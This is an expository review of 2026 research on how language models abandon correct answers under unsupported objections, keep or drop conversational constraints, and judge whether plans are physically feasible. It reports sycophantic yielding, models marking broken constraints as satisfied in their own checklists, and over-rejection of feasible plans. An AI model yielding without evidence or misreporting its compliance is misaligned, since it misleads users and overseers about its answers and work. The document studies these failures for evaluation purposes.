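Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight objections in random order. These included expressions of doubt, suggested wrong answers, claims of expertise, claims that most people disagreed, and insults. None contained evidence. The last column below, calculated from the researchers' counts, gives the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned at least once.

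| Model | Correct at first | Average accuracy after objections | Abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |

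Claude 4.5 had the best initial accuracy but abandoned more than half of its correct answers at some point. Its average accuracy after objections is much less alarming because it usually returned to the right answer later. A user who stops after the first objection never sees that recovery. The researchers therefore also calculate a position-weighted score:

Position-weighted consistency = Σ sᵢγⁱ

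Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer in position i of the sequence is right and 0 if it is wrong, and γ is less than one half. One early failure therefore outweighs failures in all later positions combined. On this score, all of the nine models except Claude 4.5 did significantly better than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning.

Several models in the table had higher accuracy after the objections than before them. Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra turns to recover from errors, but their design can't show this. They disputed only correct answers, so the later accuracy starts from 100%.

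Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection against every model, while claiming expertise was the least effective overall. The researchers attribute half of the failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but they assign these labels largely by which objection came before the failure. The two labels cover five of the eight objections, so half is not a surprisingly large share.

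Newer models do fairly well on a related test. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. A model may reject correct work because it can't solve the problem, so the benchmark also reports results for just the problems each model had solved on its own. On these, the commercial models still rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the fewest, at 1.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5%.

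### Changing an answer for good reasons

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score when testers dispute only correct answers. It would also be useless to a user who had found a real mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of change, which a tester can score as follows:

Unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned after an objection without new information / answers right at first

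Rational updating = wrong answers corrected after relevant evidence / answers wrong at first

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first abandons 4 of its right answers under pressure (5%) and corrects 5 of its 20 wrong ones when given evidence (25%). The second abandons 8 right answers (10%) but corrects 18 wrong ones (90%). The first model would do better on a test that measures only how often models abandon right answers, although it ends with 81 right answers and the second ends with 90.

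*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) included tests in which a model first answered a question wrong and a user or another source then endorsed the correct answer. Models that appeared less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users against the facts, also tended to be less willing to revise their answers when they should.

*FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test, SycEval, for counting both changes from right answers to wrong ones and changes from wrong answers to right ones in its overall sycophancy rate. A model that corrects itself after a valid objection therefore gets a worse score.

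Even when testers measure both rates, a model that agrees with everyone will score perfectly on rational updating if the only evidence is a user asserting the right answer. Testers can detect this by asserting wrong answers in the same words. A harder test would pair sound arguments for right answers with equally confident but flawed arguments for wrong ones, so that the model has to judge the argument.

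*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even an objection that adds no information can prompt a model to correct itself if the permitted reply is long enough for the model to reason before answering. Testers should therefore set the same length limit for every model and report it.

### Consistency without an answer key

Differences in ability complicate these comparisons, because a stronger model starts with more right answers to keep and fewer wrong ones to correct. One way to avoid this is to compare a model's behavior with its own confidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model should not defer to the user more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that rarely defers and one that often does can both meet this condition. In an analysis by Li and colleagues, low-confidence correct answers changed 9.3% of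 the time and high-confidence ones 6.2%, which is consistent with the condition. The same analysis found that confidence barely predicted whether an answer was correct, so a model can meet the condition even when its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. For instance, a question might ask for any one of four prime numbers. Whichever option the model chooses, what it writes next should agree with that choice. They found that larger models were not necessarily more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors.

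## Telling forgetting apart from failure to apply a constraint

When an answer breaks a rule from an earlier turn, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may be unable to restate the rule, or it may be able to restate it and still not follow it. Developers need to know which, because a better memory system would do little to help a model that already has the rule available.

A forked probe can distinguish forgetting a constraint from failing to apply it. Suppose a user asks at the start of a conversation for every reply to have exactly three bullet points, and a tester wants to check turn 12. The tester makes two copies of the conversation up to that point. In the first, the next message asks the model to list the rules that currently apply. In the second, it is an ordinary request, such as a comparison of two train routes. The tester then checks whether the first reply states the rule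 correctly and counts the bullet points in the second. Making both requests in one conversation would spoil the test, because restating the rule would remind the model of it just before the task.

| Restates the rule? | Follows the rule? | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model remembers and applies the rule | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Failure to apply the rule | Check answers against the rule and ask for a new attempt, or train the model to follow it |
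| No | No | Forgetting | Repeat the rule, or retrieve it from a stored record |
| No | Yes | Chance, habit or a faulty probe | Measure how often answers satisfy the rule when nobody asks for it, and reword the probe |

A model that restates a rule and then breaks it may be unable to follow it. If it can't count its own words, it is as likely to miss a 50-word limit in the first turn as in the twelfth. To rule this out, the tester needs a control that gives the rule and the task in one message.

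### Forked probes in StateTrack-Bench

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, introduce StateTrack-Bench, in which each conversation has one standing constraint: a numerical limit, a format, a persona, a fact to remember, or a rule such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50. The user's later messages stay on the topic without repeating the constraint, and some make it harder to follow. For instance, after asking for three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of several approaches. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 probes per model.

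Their main score, joint retention, is the share of answers that satisfy both the current request and the standing constraint. For the forked probes, let r equal 1 if the model restates the rule correctly, let b equal 1 if it follows the rule, and let N be the number of probes. Zhu and Yuan then define two measures of what they call State Integrity Collapse (SIC):

SIC⁺ = (1/N) Σ 1{r = 1 and b = 0}

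SIC⁻ = (1/N) Σ 1{r = 0 and b = 1}

SIC⁺ is the share of probes on which the model states the rule but breaks it, and SIC⁻ is the share on which it follows the rule but can't state it. Subtracting average compliance from average recall could hide both. If 10 probes in 100 showed recall without compliance and another 10 showed the reverse, the difference would be zero even though 20 probes had a mismatch.

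Joint retention ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other five models all scored above 90%. The average over the seven models barely changed as conversations grew longer, falling from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. After 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could still restate the rule after 84.4% of theirs.

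The 88.6% figure is less reliable because an answer can fail the joint score by following the rule but handling the request badly, which is neither forgetting nor failure to apply the rule. To check this, Zhu and Yuan scored the request and the rule separately in a smaller audit of 70 answers. Of the 30 answers that failed the joint score, only 13 broke the rule, and the models could restate the rule in three of those 13 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rule seven times in the audit and restated it in none of those cases, whereas in the main test it had restated the rule after 43 of its 47 failures.

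A second audit supports the original claim. It covered the other six models and used only numerical, format and logical rules, in conversations of up to 50 turns. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in seven of 72 cases and could restate it every time. Five of the seven violations involved a numerical rule that required the model to count something in its own answer, so those five may reflect poor counting more than any effect of the conversation.

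The main test can't estimate SIC⁻, because the researchers ran the restatement probe only after failures. In the 70-answer audit, ten answers followed a rule that the model didn't restate, and six of them came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one published example, Claude refused to say what the constraint was. The probe is a request for a list of every instruction the model has received, which resembles an attempt to extract confidential instructions, so some of these cases may be refusals. A question such as "How should you format your replies to me?" would be less likely to provoke a refusal, but it also gives the model a hint.

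StateTrack-Bench doesn't yet show which kinds of rule are hardest, because its published scores conflict. GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4%, but its scores in the five equally sized categories average 89.0%.

### Breaking rules that are still in view

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) used forked probes on a more open-ended task. His benchmark, DriftBench (unrelated to Kawada's DRIFT-Bench), contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints (such as a budget or a minimum sample size) and several banned moves. The model has to propose a study that respects them.

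Seven models worked on every brief under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 scored runs. In the first condition, the model wrote its proposal in a single turn. In the second, the conversation lasted six turns and the user mostly said "Continue." In the third, the user pressed for improvements over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." The fourth was the same as the third, except that the model had to pause twice to go back over the brief.

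After each of the first five turns, the model restated the brief in response to a forked probe. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the final proposal's adherence to the hard constraints from 0 to 4. Kruthof counts a run as "knows-but-violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and the proposal scored below 4. The table gives the results under pressure, with the change in adherence from the single-turn condition.

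| Model | Knows-but-violates rate | Hard constraints not fully met | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 3.9% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 2.9% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 2.6% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 7.0% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 7.6% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 15.2% | −0.70 |

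Llama had a knows-but-violates rate of 93.4% even though it fully met about 85% of the hard constraints on average, because one imperfectly handled constraint is enough to count against a run. In 91.1% of the knows-but-violates runs, the score was 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously without plainly breaking it. These results depend on the grader. A second judge gave every model a higher rate, and human raters found more outright violations.

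The probe also doesn't test memory. The brief stayed in the model's context, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window, so the model could copy the brief when asked. All 1,423 final restatements that weren't cut off by a length limit passed the 80% threshold. The recall condition therefore excluded almost nothing, and the knows-but-violates rate is effectively the rate of imperfect adherence. The probe does show that the models had access to the constraints they failed to meet.

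Some of those failures were not caused by the length of the conversation. When Kruthof had the judge score each turn, 42.1% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals already fell short at turn 1, before any pressure. The share rose to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. In a small pilot with programming tasks, Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, but also in 19 of 20 runs with a single request. Without the single-request runs, a tester could easily have attributed the failures to the pressure.

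Reviewing the brief helped some models, lowering Qwen3-235B's rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but left Llama's rate almost unchanged at 92.1%. Zhu and Yuan likewise found that repeating the active rule at every turn recovered 62% of the compliance their models had lost. A reminder can evidently help a model that could state the rule all along, so improvement after a reminder is not evidence of forgetting.

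The models' own checks didn't catch the problems the judge found. Kruthof asked the models for a checklist of constraints at the end, and he compared five models' checklists with the judge's findings. Of the 282 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken, 229 appeared in the model's checklist. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and none as a problem.

### Why one curve is flat and another steep

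StateTrack-Bench and Kawada's solver-checked puzzles vary different things, so the nearly flat averages in the first don't necessarily conflict with the steep turn-by-turn decline in the second. StateTrack-Bench adds more conversation between turn 3 and turn 12 but keeps a single rule. Kawada's puzzles keep adding constraints, reaching about 12 by the end, and an answer has to satisfy all of them.

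A model that follows old rules as reliably as new ones will therefore have a flat curve in StateTrack-Bench and a falling one in Kawada's test, even though it forgets nothing. Each new constraint also leaves the puzzle with fewer valid solutions, which makes later turns even harder. Zhu and Yuan saw a hint of this effect when they gave models two rules at once and only 76.5% of 34 answers followed both.

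Conversation length does seem to matter. In a pilot with one rule per conversation, GPT-5.4's joint retention fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. Testers should therefore vary the number of turns and the number of rules separately, because their effects can't be separated if both increase together.

### What remains inside the model after a change

Users also change their minds. Someone looking for a restaurant in the north of a city may switch to the south, leaving both "north" and "south" in the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examines what happens inside eight models with downloadable weights, using dialogues where an assistant searches for hotels, restaurants and similar services.

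They first trained simple classifiers to read values from the models' internal activations. After a value changed, a classifier could identify the old value from the activations at the user's first mention of it with 87% to 90% accuracy. It could identify the new value from the activations at its own mention with 89% to 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The result for the old value is unsurprising, because later text can't alter the activations of earlier text in these models, and it doesn't prove that the model uses the old value.

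To test that, Dokme and Heck prevented the model from attending to the old mention when it chose what to do next. They used pairs of dialogues that were identical except for a closing message that either left the old value in force or replaced it. Hiding the mention lowered the log-probability of the old value, relative to the new one, by 14.7 on average when the old value was still in force and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. A change therefore weakens the old value's influence but doesn't remove it. Four turns after a change, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

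This influence causes mistakes. Dokme and Heck hid the old mention in cases where a model had searched with an outdated value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 47 of 121 (39%) by a Llama model with 8 billion. Hiding other text corrected only 7% to 11% of errors.

They also studied searches that left out a constraint altogether, and sorted 687 such omissions by the Qwen model:

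- In 230 cases, the activations gave no sign that the missing field, such as the area of the city, was relevant.
- In 38 cases, the model registered the field but favored a wrong value.
- In 197 cases, it registered the field and did not favor a wrong value, yet left the constraint out of the search.
- The remaining 222 cases were unclear.

The researchers then added only the name of the missing field to the search and let the model fill in the value. This repaired 93% of the omissions in which the model had registered the field and favored no wrong value, 48% of those in which it had not registered the field, and 13% of those in which it favored a wrong value. This method requires access to the model's activations. A forked probe works on any model but would have trouble making these distinctions.

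### Rules that the user withdraws

A model that never dropped a rule would do very well on a test where rules never change. It would also keep writing in bullet points after the user had asked it to stop. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, test for this with conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, amends and withdraws rules, such as a word limit or a requirement to write in capitals. Programs check each answer against two sets of rules, those still in force and those the user has withdrawn or replaced:

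Persistence = rules in force that the answer satisfies / all rules in force

Relapse = withdrawn rules that the answer still satisfies / all withdrawn rules

An answer can satisfy a withdrawn rule by accident. After the user lifts a ban on the word "very", about 95% of answers will still not contain it. Varshney and Yadav therefore measure how often ordinary answers satisfy each kind of rule, and leave a rule out of the relapse score if more than 10% of ordinary answers satisfy it.

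They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, the model learned to list the active and withdrawn rules before each answer. In the second, it learned to prefer its own correct answers over those that followed a withdrawn rule. The table shows results on 300 conversations, some with kinds of rules absent from training. A conversation counts as successful if the model satisfies every active rule at every turn and never relapses.

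| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Trained to track rules | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| Also trained against relapse | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Original, given a correct list of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

Training the model to track rules nearly doubled its relapse rate. On kinds of rule it had seen in training, its list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but its relapse rate was 25.8%, compared with 11.0% for the original model. In these relapses, the model wrote down that a rule no longer applied and then followed it anyway. On the conversations in the table, the list was right only about half the time, so poor tracking may explain some of the relapse there. The increase did not appear in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, but training against relapse worked on both models. Llama's score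 on a standard test of single-turn instructions fell from 72.5% to 66.0% over the whole training, and nearly all of that drop came from learning to track rules.

Reminders can increase relapse when rules change. Relapse rose to 38.0% when Varshney and Yadav gave the original Llama a list that also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them.

Stronger models seem to relapse much less. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), users of a coding assistant asked for extra functions and then withdrew one of the requests. An 8-billion-parameter model still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases after two such requests and in 40.3% after eight. Two stronger models showed no relapse. Similarly, Zhu and Yuan's seven models followed an outdated rule in only one of 35 answers. When the researchers inserted an outdated list of rules into the conversation,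 that number rose to 26. For strong models, an external memory that nobody updates may be a bigger risk than the model's tendency to relapse.

Changing an instruction doesn't always withdraw it. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) gives each instruction one of six states: active, superseded, revoked, expired, dormant (its condition isn't met) or in conflict with a higher-priority instruction. If a user asks the model to skip the usual table "this once", the request for tables should apply again in the next turn. A test that recorded the exception as a withdrawal would penalize the model for correctly including a table. Yang also doesn't penalize answers that satisfy both an old rule and its replacement. For example, if the user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word answer satisfies both limits and isn't evidence that the model went back to the old one.

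In a method called StateIF, Yang used these states to train three Qwen3 models. Their scores on five existing benchmarks rose by an average of 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. On one benchmark whose rules accumulate and change, the original models lost between 16 and 33 points over 30 turns, while the trained ones lost three or less. These benchmarks mainly score whether models follow the rules still in force, so the gains don't measure how well the models stop following old ones.

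### Changes that the user never announces

Sometimes a request changes so gradually that nobody states a new rule. *TurnFlow*, a benchmark by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), includes such cases among its 490 scenarios. A simulated user reacts to the model's replies and reveals facts in stages, and the benchmark scores the final response against a list of required and forbidden elements.

The nine models tested passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios. They passed 87% to 96% of those that required keeping track of several explicit constraints. On average, they passed about 57% of the scenarios in which constraints conflicted or a hard rule had to override a preference. They passed only about 25% when the project grew beyond what was feasible or when later requests diverted the conversation from an unresolved decision.

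In one scenario, a beginner wants an Excel sheet to track inventory. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, a link to a payment system, live updates across several shops, automatic orders and demand forecasts, then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. The model wrote that the project had become complex but still supplied a schedule, so it failed the test. This looks like a failure to apply information the model had just stated. However, the user had set no rule against giving a schedule, so the verdict depends on the benchmark designers' view of what a good adviser would do.

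Chen and colleagues also took scenarios that a model consistently failed and put all the user's information into one prompt. Many of the failures became passes, so the models could often solve the task when they had everything at once. The researchers then gave models that had failed a scenario the full conversation of a model that had passed it, and asked only for the final response. This turned 62.5% of the failures into passes. Giving passing models the conversation of a model that had failed turned 60.4% of passes into failures. When models received their own earlier conversations again, none of the verdicts changed. A tester who uses forked probes should therefore copy each model's own conversation, because results from a shared history would partly reflect the model that wrote it.

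## Testing whether a described plan is physically possible

The constraints in the last two sections came from a user, who could change or withdraw them. A user can't change the fact that an oven holds one temperature at a time, and most people who ask for a plan wouldn't think to mention it. A test of physical feasibility therefore has to cover constraints that the prompt implies as well as those it states.

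### Kinds of physical constraint

| Kind | A plan that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Quantities and units | Pump 3 cubic metres of water into a 300-litre tank |
| Conservation | Run a 50-watt heater for five hours from a battery that stores 100 watt-hours |
| Geometry and support | Slide a 90 cm fridge into an 80 cm gap |
| Preconditions of actions | Fetch a ladder from a locked store before collecting the key |
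| Limits of equipment | Measure a 500 Hz signal with a sensor that takes 500 readings per second |

The last plan fails because a sensor has to take more than two readings per cycle, so this signal needs over 1,000 per second.

If a plan includes estimates, the tester also has to decide how accurate they must be. *QUANTIPHY* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models estimate the size, speed or acceleration of objects in videos. Each answer's score is the share of ten thresholds, from 90% down to 5%, that its relative error stays below. If a car is 3 metres long, an answer of 3.1 metres scores 1, 4 metres scores 0.6 and 31 metres scores 0. The models relied heavily on general knowledge and made little use of the video and the measurement supplied with it, so some test items should contain unusual values.

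### Knowing a law and noticing that a plan breaks it

A model can know a constraint and still propose something that violates it. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. Four chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

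*BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions of this type and concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving in 20 trials with the plain question, but chose it in 85% of trials when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task first, even though that prompt added no facts about cars. But Jo tested only one question and had no version in which walking was right, so the prompt may simply have made the model favor driving.

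### Building a pair of plans

A tester can avoid this ambiguity by writing each plan in two versions that differ in one fact. Suppose a feasible plan describes moving equipment to the third floor of a workshop. The equipment list gives a pump's weight as 320 kg, and a later paragraph mentions a 150 kg crate of spare parts. The building notes give the lift's limit as 500 kg. In step 4, the movers send the pump and the crate up together, with nobody in the lift. The load is 470 kg, so the plan works.

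To make the infeasible version, the tester changes the crate's weight to 210 kg. Each item is still within the limit, but together they weigh 530 kg. The tester then asks whether someone could carry out the plan as written and, if not, which step fails and why. A model that rejects the plan should get full credit only if it identifies the overloaded lift, because it could also reject the plan for an irrelevant reason, such as missing insurance.

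Two further versions help to show whether a model that accepts the infeasible plan lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to apply it. One adds a sentence to the plan giving the total weight as 530 kg. The other replaces the plan with the question "Can a lift with a 500 kg limit safely carry 530 kg?" A model that gets this question wrong lacks the knowledge that a lift can't safely carry more than its limit. If it answers correctly but accepts the plan that states the total, it didn't compare the load with the limit. If it goes wrong only when it has to add the weights itself, it probably overlooked that the two items travel together.

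The tester should keep the feasible version, or twin, for the same reason that a test of self-auditing needs correct solutions: without it, rejecting everything would earn a perfect score. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a fairer score:

Selectivity = P(reject | infeasible) − P(reject | feasible)

Suppose one model rejects all 100 infeasible plans and all 100 feasible ones, while another rejects 80 of the infeasible plans and 10 of the feasible ones. On the infeasible plans alone, the first model scores higher, 100% to 80%. But its selectivity (the rejection rate for infeasible plans minus the rate for feasible ones) is 0, while the second model's is 0.7.

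Something close to the first case has happened. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a model checked plans for a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names. It rejected all 100 plans that contained an impossible action, but also 97 of the 100 correct plans.

Current models make the same mistake less often. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday decisions in which changing one fact reverses the right choice. One pair replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. All ten models tested were more likely to apply a constraint that was absent (12% to 39% of the time) than to miss one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, but it ranked fourth on selectivity because it also applied constraints that were absent. The models missed constraints most often on questions like the car wash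 one, where an object has to be at the destination. They got 73% of these right, compared with 92% to 100% of other kinds.

Measuring selectivity can also show that a prompt only appears to help. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, its accuracy barely changed where a constraint applied, but its false alarm rate rose by about five percentage points.

Pairs like these need careful checking. Li and colleagues required at least four of five human raters to agree on the right choice in every version, and two auditors to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The grader also needs separate instructions for each version. When they gave a GPT-5.4 judge the same description of the constraint for both versions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without the constraint as wrong.

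### PhysDox: faults in experimental protocols

*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer plans. Each plan is a protocol for an experiment that measures signals from the body with muscle electrodes, radar, brain-wave sensors, motion sensors, optical blood-pressure sensors or throat microphones. The model labels each protocol as valid, as having a minor issue (it would work but is poorly designed) or as having a fatal violation (nobody could carry it out as described). For fatal violations, the model must also identify which of 12 types of constraint the protocol breaks.

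The main set contains 683 protocols written by experts: 232 valid, 74 with minor issues and 377 with fatal violations. Two annotators labelled each one independently and agreed on 91.4% of them, and a senior expert settled the rest. A language model, MiMo v2.5 Pro, wrote many of the 5,000 protocols in a second set. To produce invalid protocols, the researchers told it to write a plausible protocol with exactly one fatal flaw of a given type. Programs then removed incomplete and duplicate protocols. Because MiMo was also one of the models tested, the researchers base their conclusions on the expert set.

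Not all of the 12 types are strictly physical. One published example involves measuring blood pressure in healthy volunteers with a catheter inside an artery, which is possible but unsafe and probably unethical.

The table shows the results for four of the models, each in one of its better configurations. Macro-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label, averaged over the three labels. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

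| Labeller | Fatal violations found | Macro-F1 | Valid protocols flagged, as published | Valid protocols flagged, minimum implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.5% | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Graduate students | 93.8% | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Non-experts | 50.9% | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% | 38.5 | 16% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8% | 53.0 | 32% | 46% |
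| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 52.6 | 16% | 31% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 43.2% | 46.3 | Not reported | 17% |

The published false-alarm rates conflict with the published accuracies. GPT-5.5 labelled 54.6% of the 683 protocols (373) correctly. Of those 373, 316 were fatal violations, so it can have labelled at most 57 of the 232 valid protocols correctly and must have flagged at least 175 (75%). The paper's false-alarm analysis gives 38 (16%). The same conflict appears in all 16 combinations of model and prompting method for which the paper reports false alarms.

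If the accuracies are right, GPT-5.5 found most of the fatal violations partly by flagging most protocols. A program that called every protocol fatal would have been slightly more accurate, at 55.2%. The comparison with experts is also incomplete because Liu and colleagues don't report how many valid protocols the experts flagged.

The valid protocols are not matched to the faulty ones, so differences in wording may reveal some of the answers. A keyword search reached a macro-F1 of 43.0, although the researchers had tuned its thresholds on the correct labels. The best model scored only 10 points higher.

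PhysDox provides evidence that a model can miss flaws it could identify if told they exist. When Liu and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 that a protocol had a fatal flaw, it identified the type of flaw 72.9% of the time. When it had to detect the flaw first, the figure fell to 49.1%. Annotators also examined the 76 fatal violations that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed. The model had failed to consider the constraint in 41 cases, and in the other 35 it had identified a problem but underestimated its severity.

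### Do complete-looking procedures mislead models?

Liu and colleagues attribute the missed violations to "scaffold bias", the tendency of models to treat a complete, professional-looking procedure as a sign that the experiment will work. In one example, a protocol uses radar to measure a person's breathing and heart rate. The equipment list includes a metal plate among the wires and adapters, and a later section places "the 5 mm plate" between the radar and the person, where it blocks the signal. The rest of the protocol is standard. As with the lift, the reader has to combine two facts from different places to find the error.

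Their main evidence comes from ranking the 12 types of violation by how implicit they are. On the six most implicit types, experts found 49.6 percentage points more violations than the average model did, compared with 24.2 points on the six most explicit types. Models also missed more violations of the types ranked as more implicit (rank correlation of 0.81).

The published results for each type don't fully support these figures. The six widest gaps average 48.0 points, so no choice of six types can give 49.6. The six narrowest average exactly 24.2, so these must be the "explicit" types. Liu and colleagues say they fixed the ranking before testing any model, but they don't publish it, so readers can't check whether a judgement made before testing separated the wide gaps from the narrow ones so perfectly. The split also puts sampling rates among the implicit types, although both numbers are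 often in the text.

Even a correct ranking would show only that models have more trouble with implicit constraints, not that a complete procedure causes the trouble, because the protocols hardly vary in completeness. Every protocol in the larger set and both published examples from the expert set have the same seven sections. The radar example also illustrates the general problem poorly, since models found 93.2% of violations of that type, a higher share than for any other type.

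A direct test would present a flawed plan and its feasible twin both as three-sentence descriptions and as full protocols, with the same flaw in both forms of the flawed plan. If completeness misleads models, they should accept the flawed plan more often in its full form. If they also accept the feasible plan more often, the extra detail has made them more lenient in general. A third version, with the short description padded with irrelevant text to the length of the full protocol, would show whether length alone has this effect.

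### Making the model state what changes

A model can also give the right answer while describing something impossible. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) tests for this with questions about pictures of physical scenes, such as a block on a slope. The model has to give the initial state, what changes and by which law, the resulting state, and its answer. For the lift, it might describe an empty lift with a 500 kg limit, add loads of 320 kg and 210 kg, get a total of 530 kg, and conclude that the lift is overloaded.

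A verifier then checks whether the initial state matches the picture, whether the change obeys the law (for instance, an object should accelerate in the direction of the net force), and whether the answer follows. It sorts errors into nine types, such as a reversed force, a wrong unit, or an answer that contradicts the description. The main score, hidden inconsistency, is a trace error rate for these descriptions, like that of Uesato and colleagues. Among seven models, it ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Bourigault also gave models the correct initial state, to see whether they had misread the picture or mispredicted the change. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by a further 19 percentage points when it was also given the correct change, so predicting the change was a major difficulty.

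These rates depend on the verifier. In an audit of 400 traces, it detected 78% of the errors that human annotators had identified, but only 64% of the errors in units and scale. Some of its rules only match words, such as "rightward" and "accelerates". A stricter version that adds a language-model judge accepted 36.3% of the traces that four commercial models wrote about the synthetic diagrams, although 79.1% of their answers were correct. At least 54% of the correct answers therefore had traces that this version rejected.

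Asking for the trace can also change the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 73.2% of questions correctly when it had to write one and 31.4% when it gave only the answer. A tester should run both conditions, because a model's score with a trace may not match its score without one.

A researcher can test a verifier by planting errors in valid traces. Bourigault made 3,200 pairs in which the faulty trace differs from the valid one by a single error, such as centimetres in place of metres. In one test, the verifier's rules alone caught 45% of planted errors of familiar kinds, but only 17% of errors of kinds held back for testing.

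*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model can identify which physical laws an event breaks. The model watches a video and selects every violated principle, such as gravity or a conservation law, from a list. On 224 items, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest micro-F1 (51.6%), which combines precision and recall over all the options. It selected exactly the right set on only 15.6% of items, and no model did so on more than 21%.

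Models did much better at choosing a change that would make an impossible event possible. GPT-6 Sol was right 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 87%. This may mean a model can recognise a repair without being able to name the law. But the repair questions used videos with a single violation and had one correct option, so they were probably easier anyway.

The violated-principles task doesn't pair its impossible cases with feasible ones, so the model never has to decide whether anything is wrong. A separate task in PhysVista suggests that this omission matters. When Peng and colleagues showed models two equally plausible real videos, the models still tended to pick one as more realistic.

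### Checking preconditions with a program

Planning benchmarks avoid some of these grading problems by describing each action formally. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks with one hand, you can put a block down only if you are holding it. Afterwards, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. If s is the set of facts that currently hold, then:

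Action a is possible if pre(a) ⊆ s

New state = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

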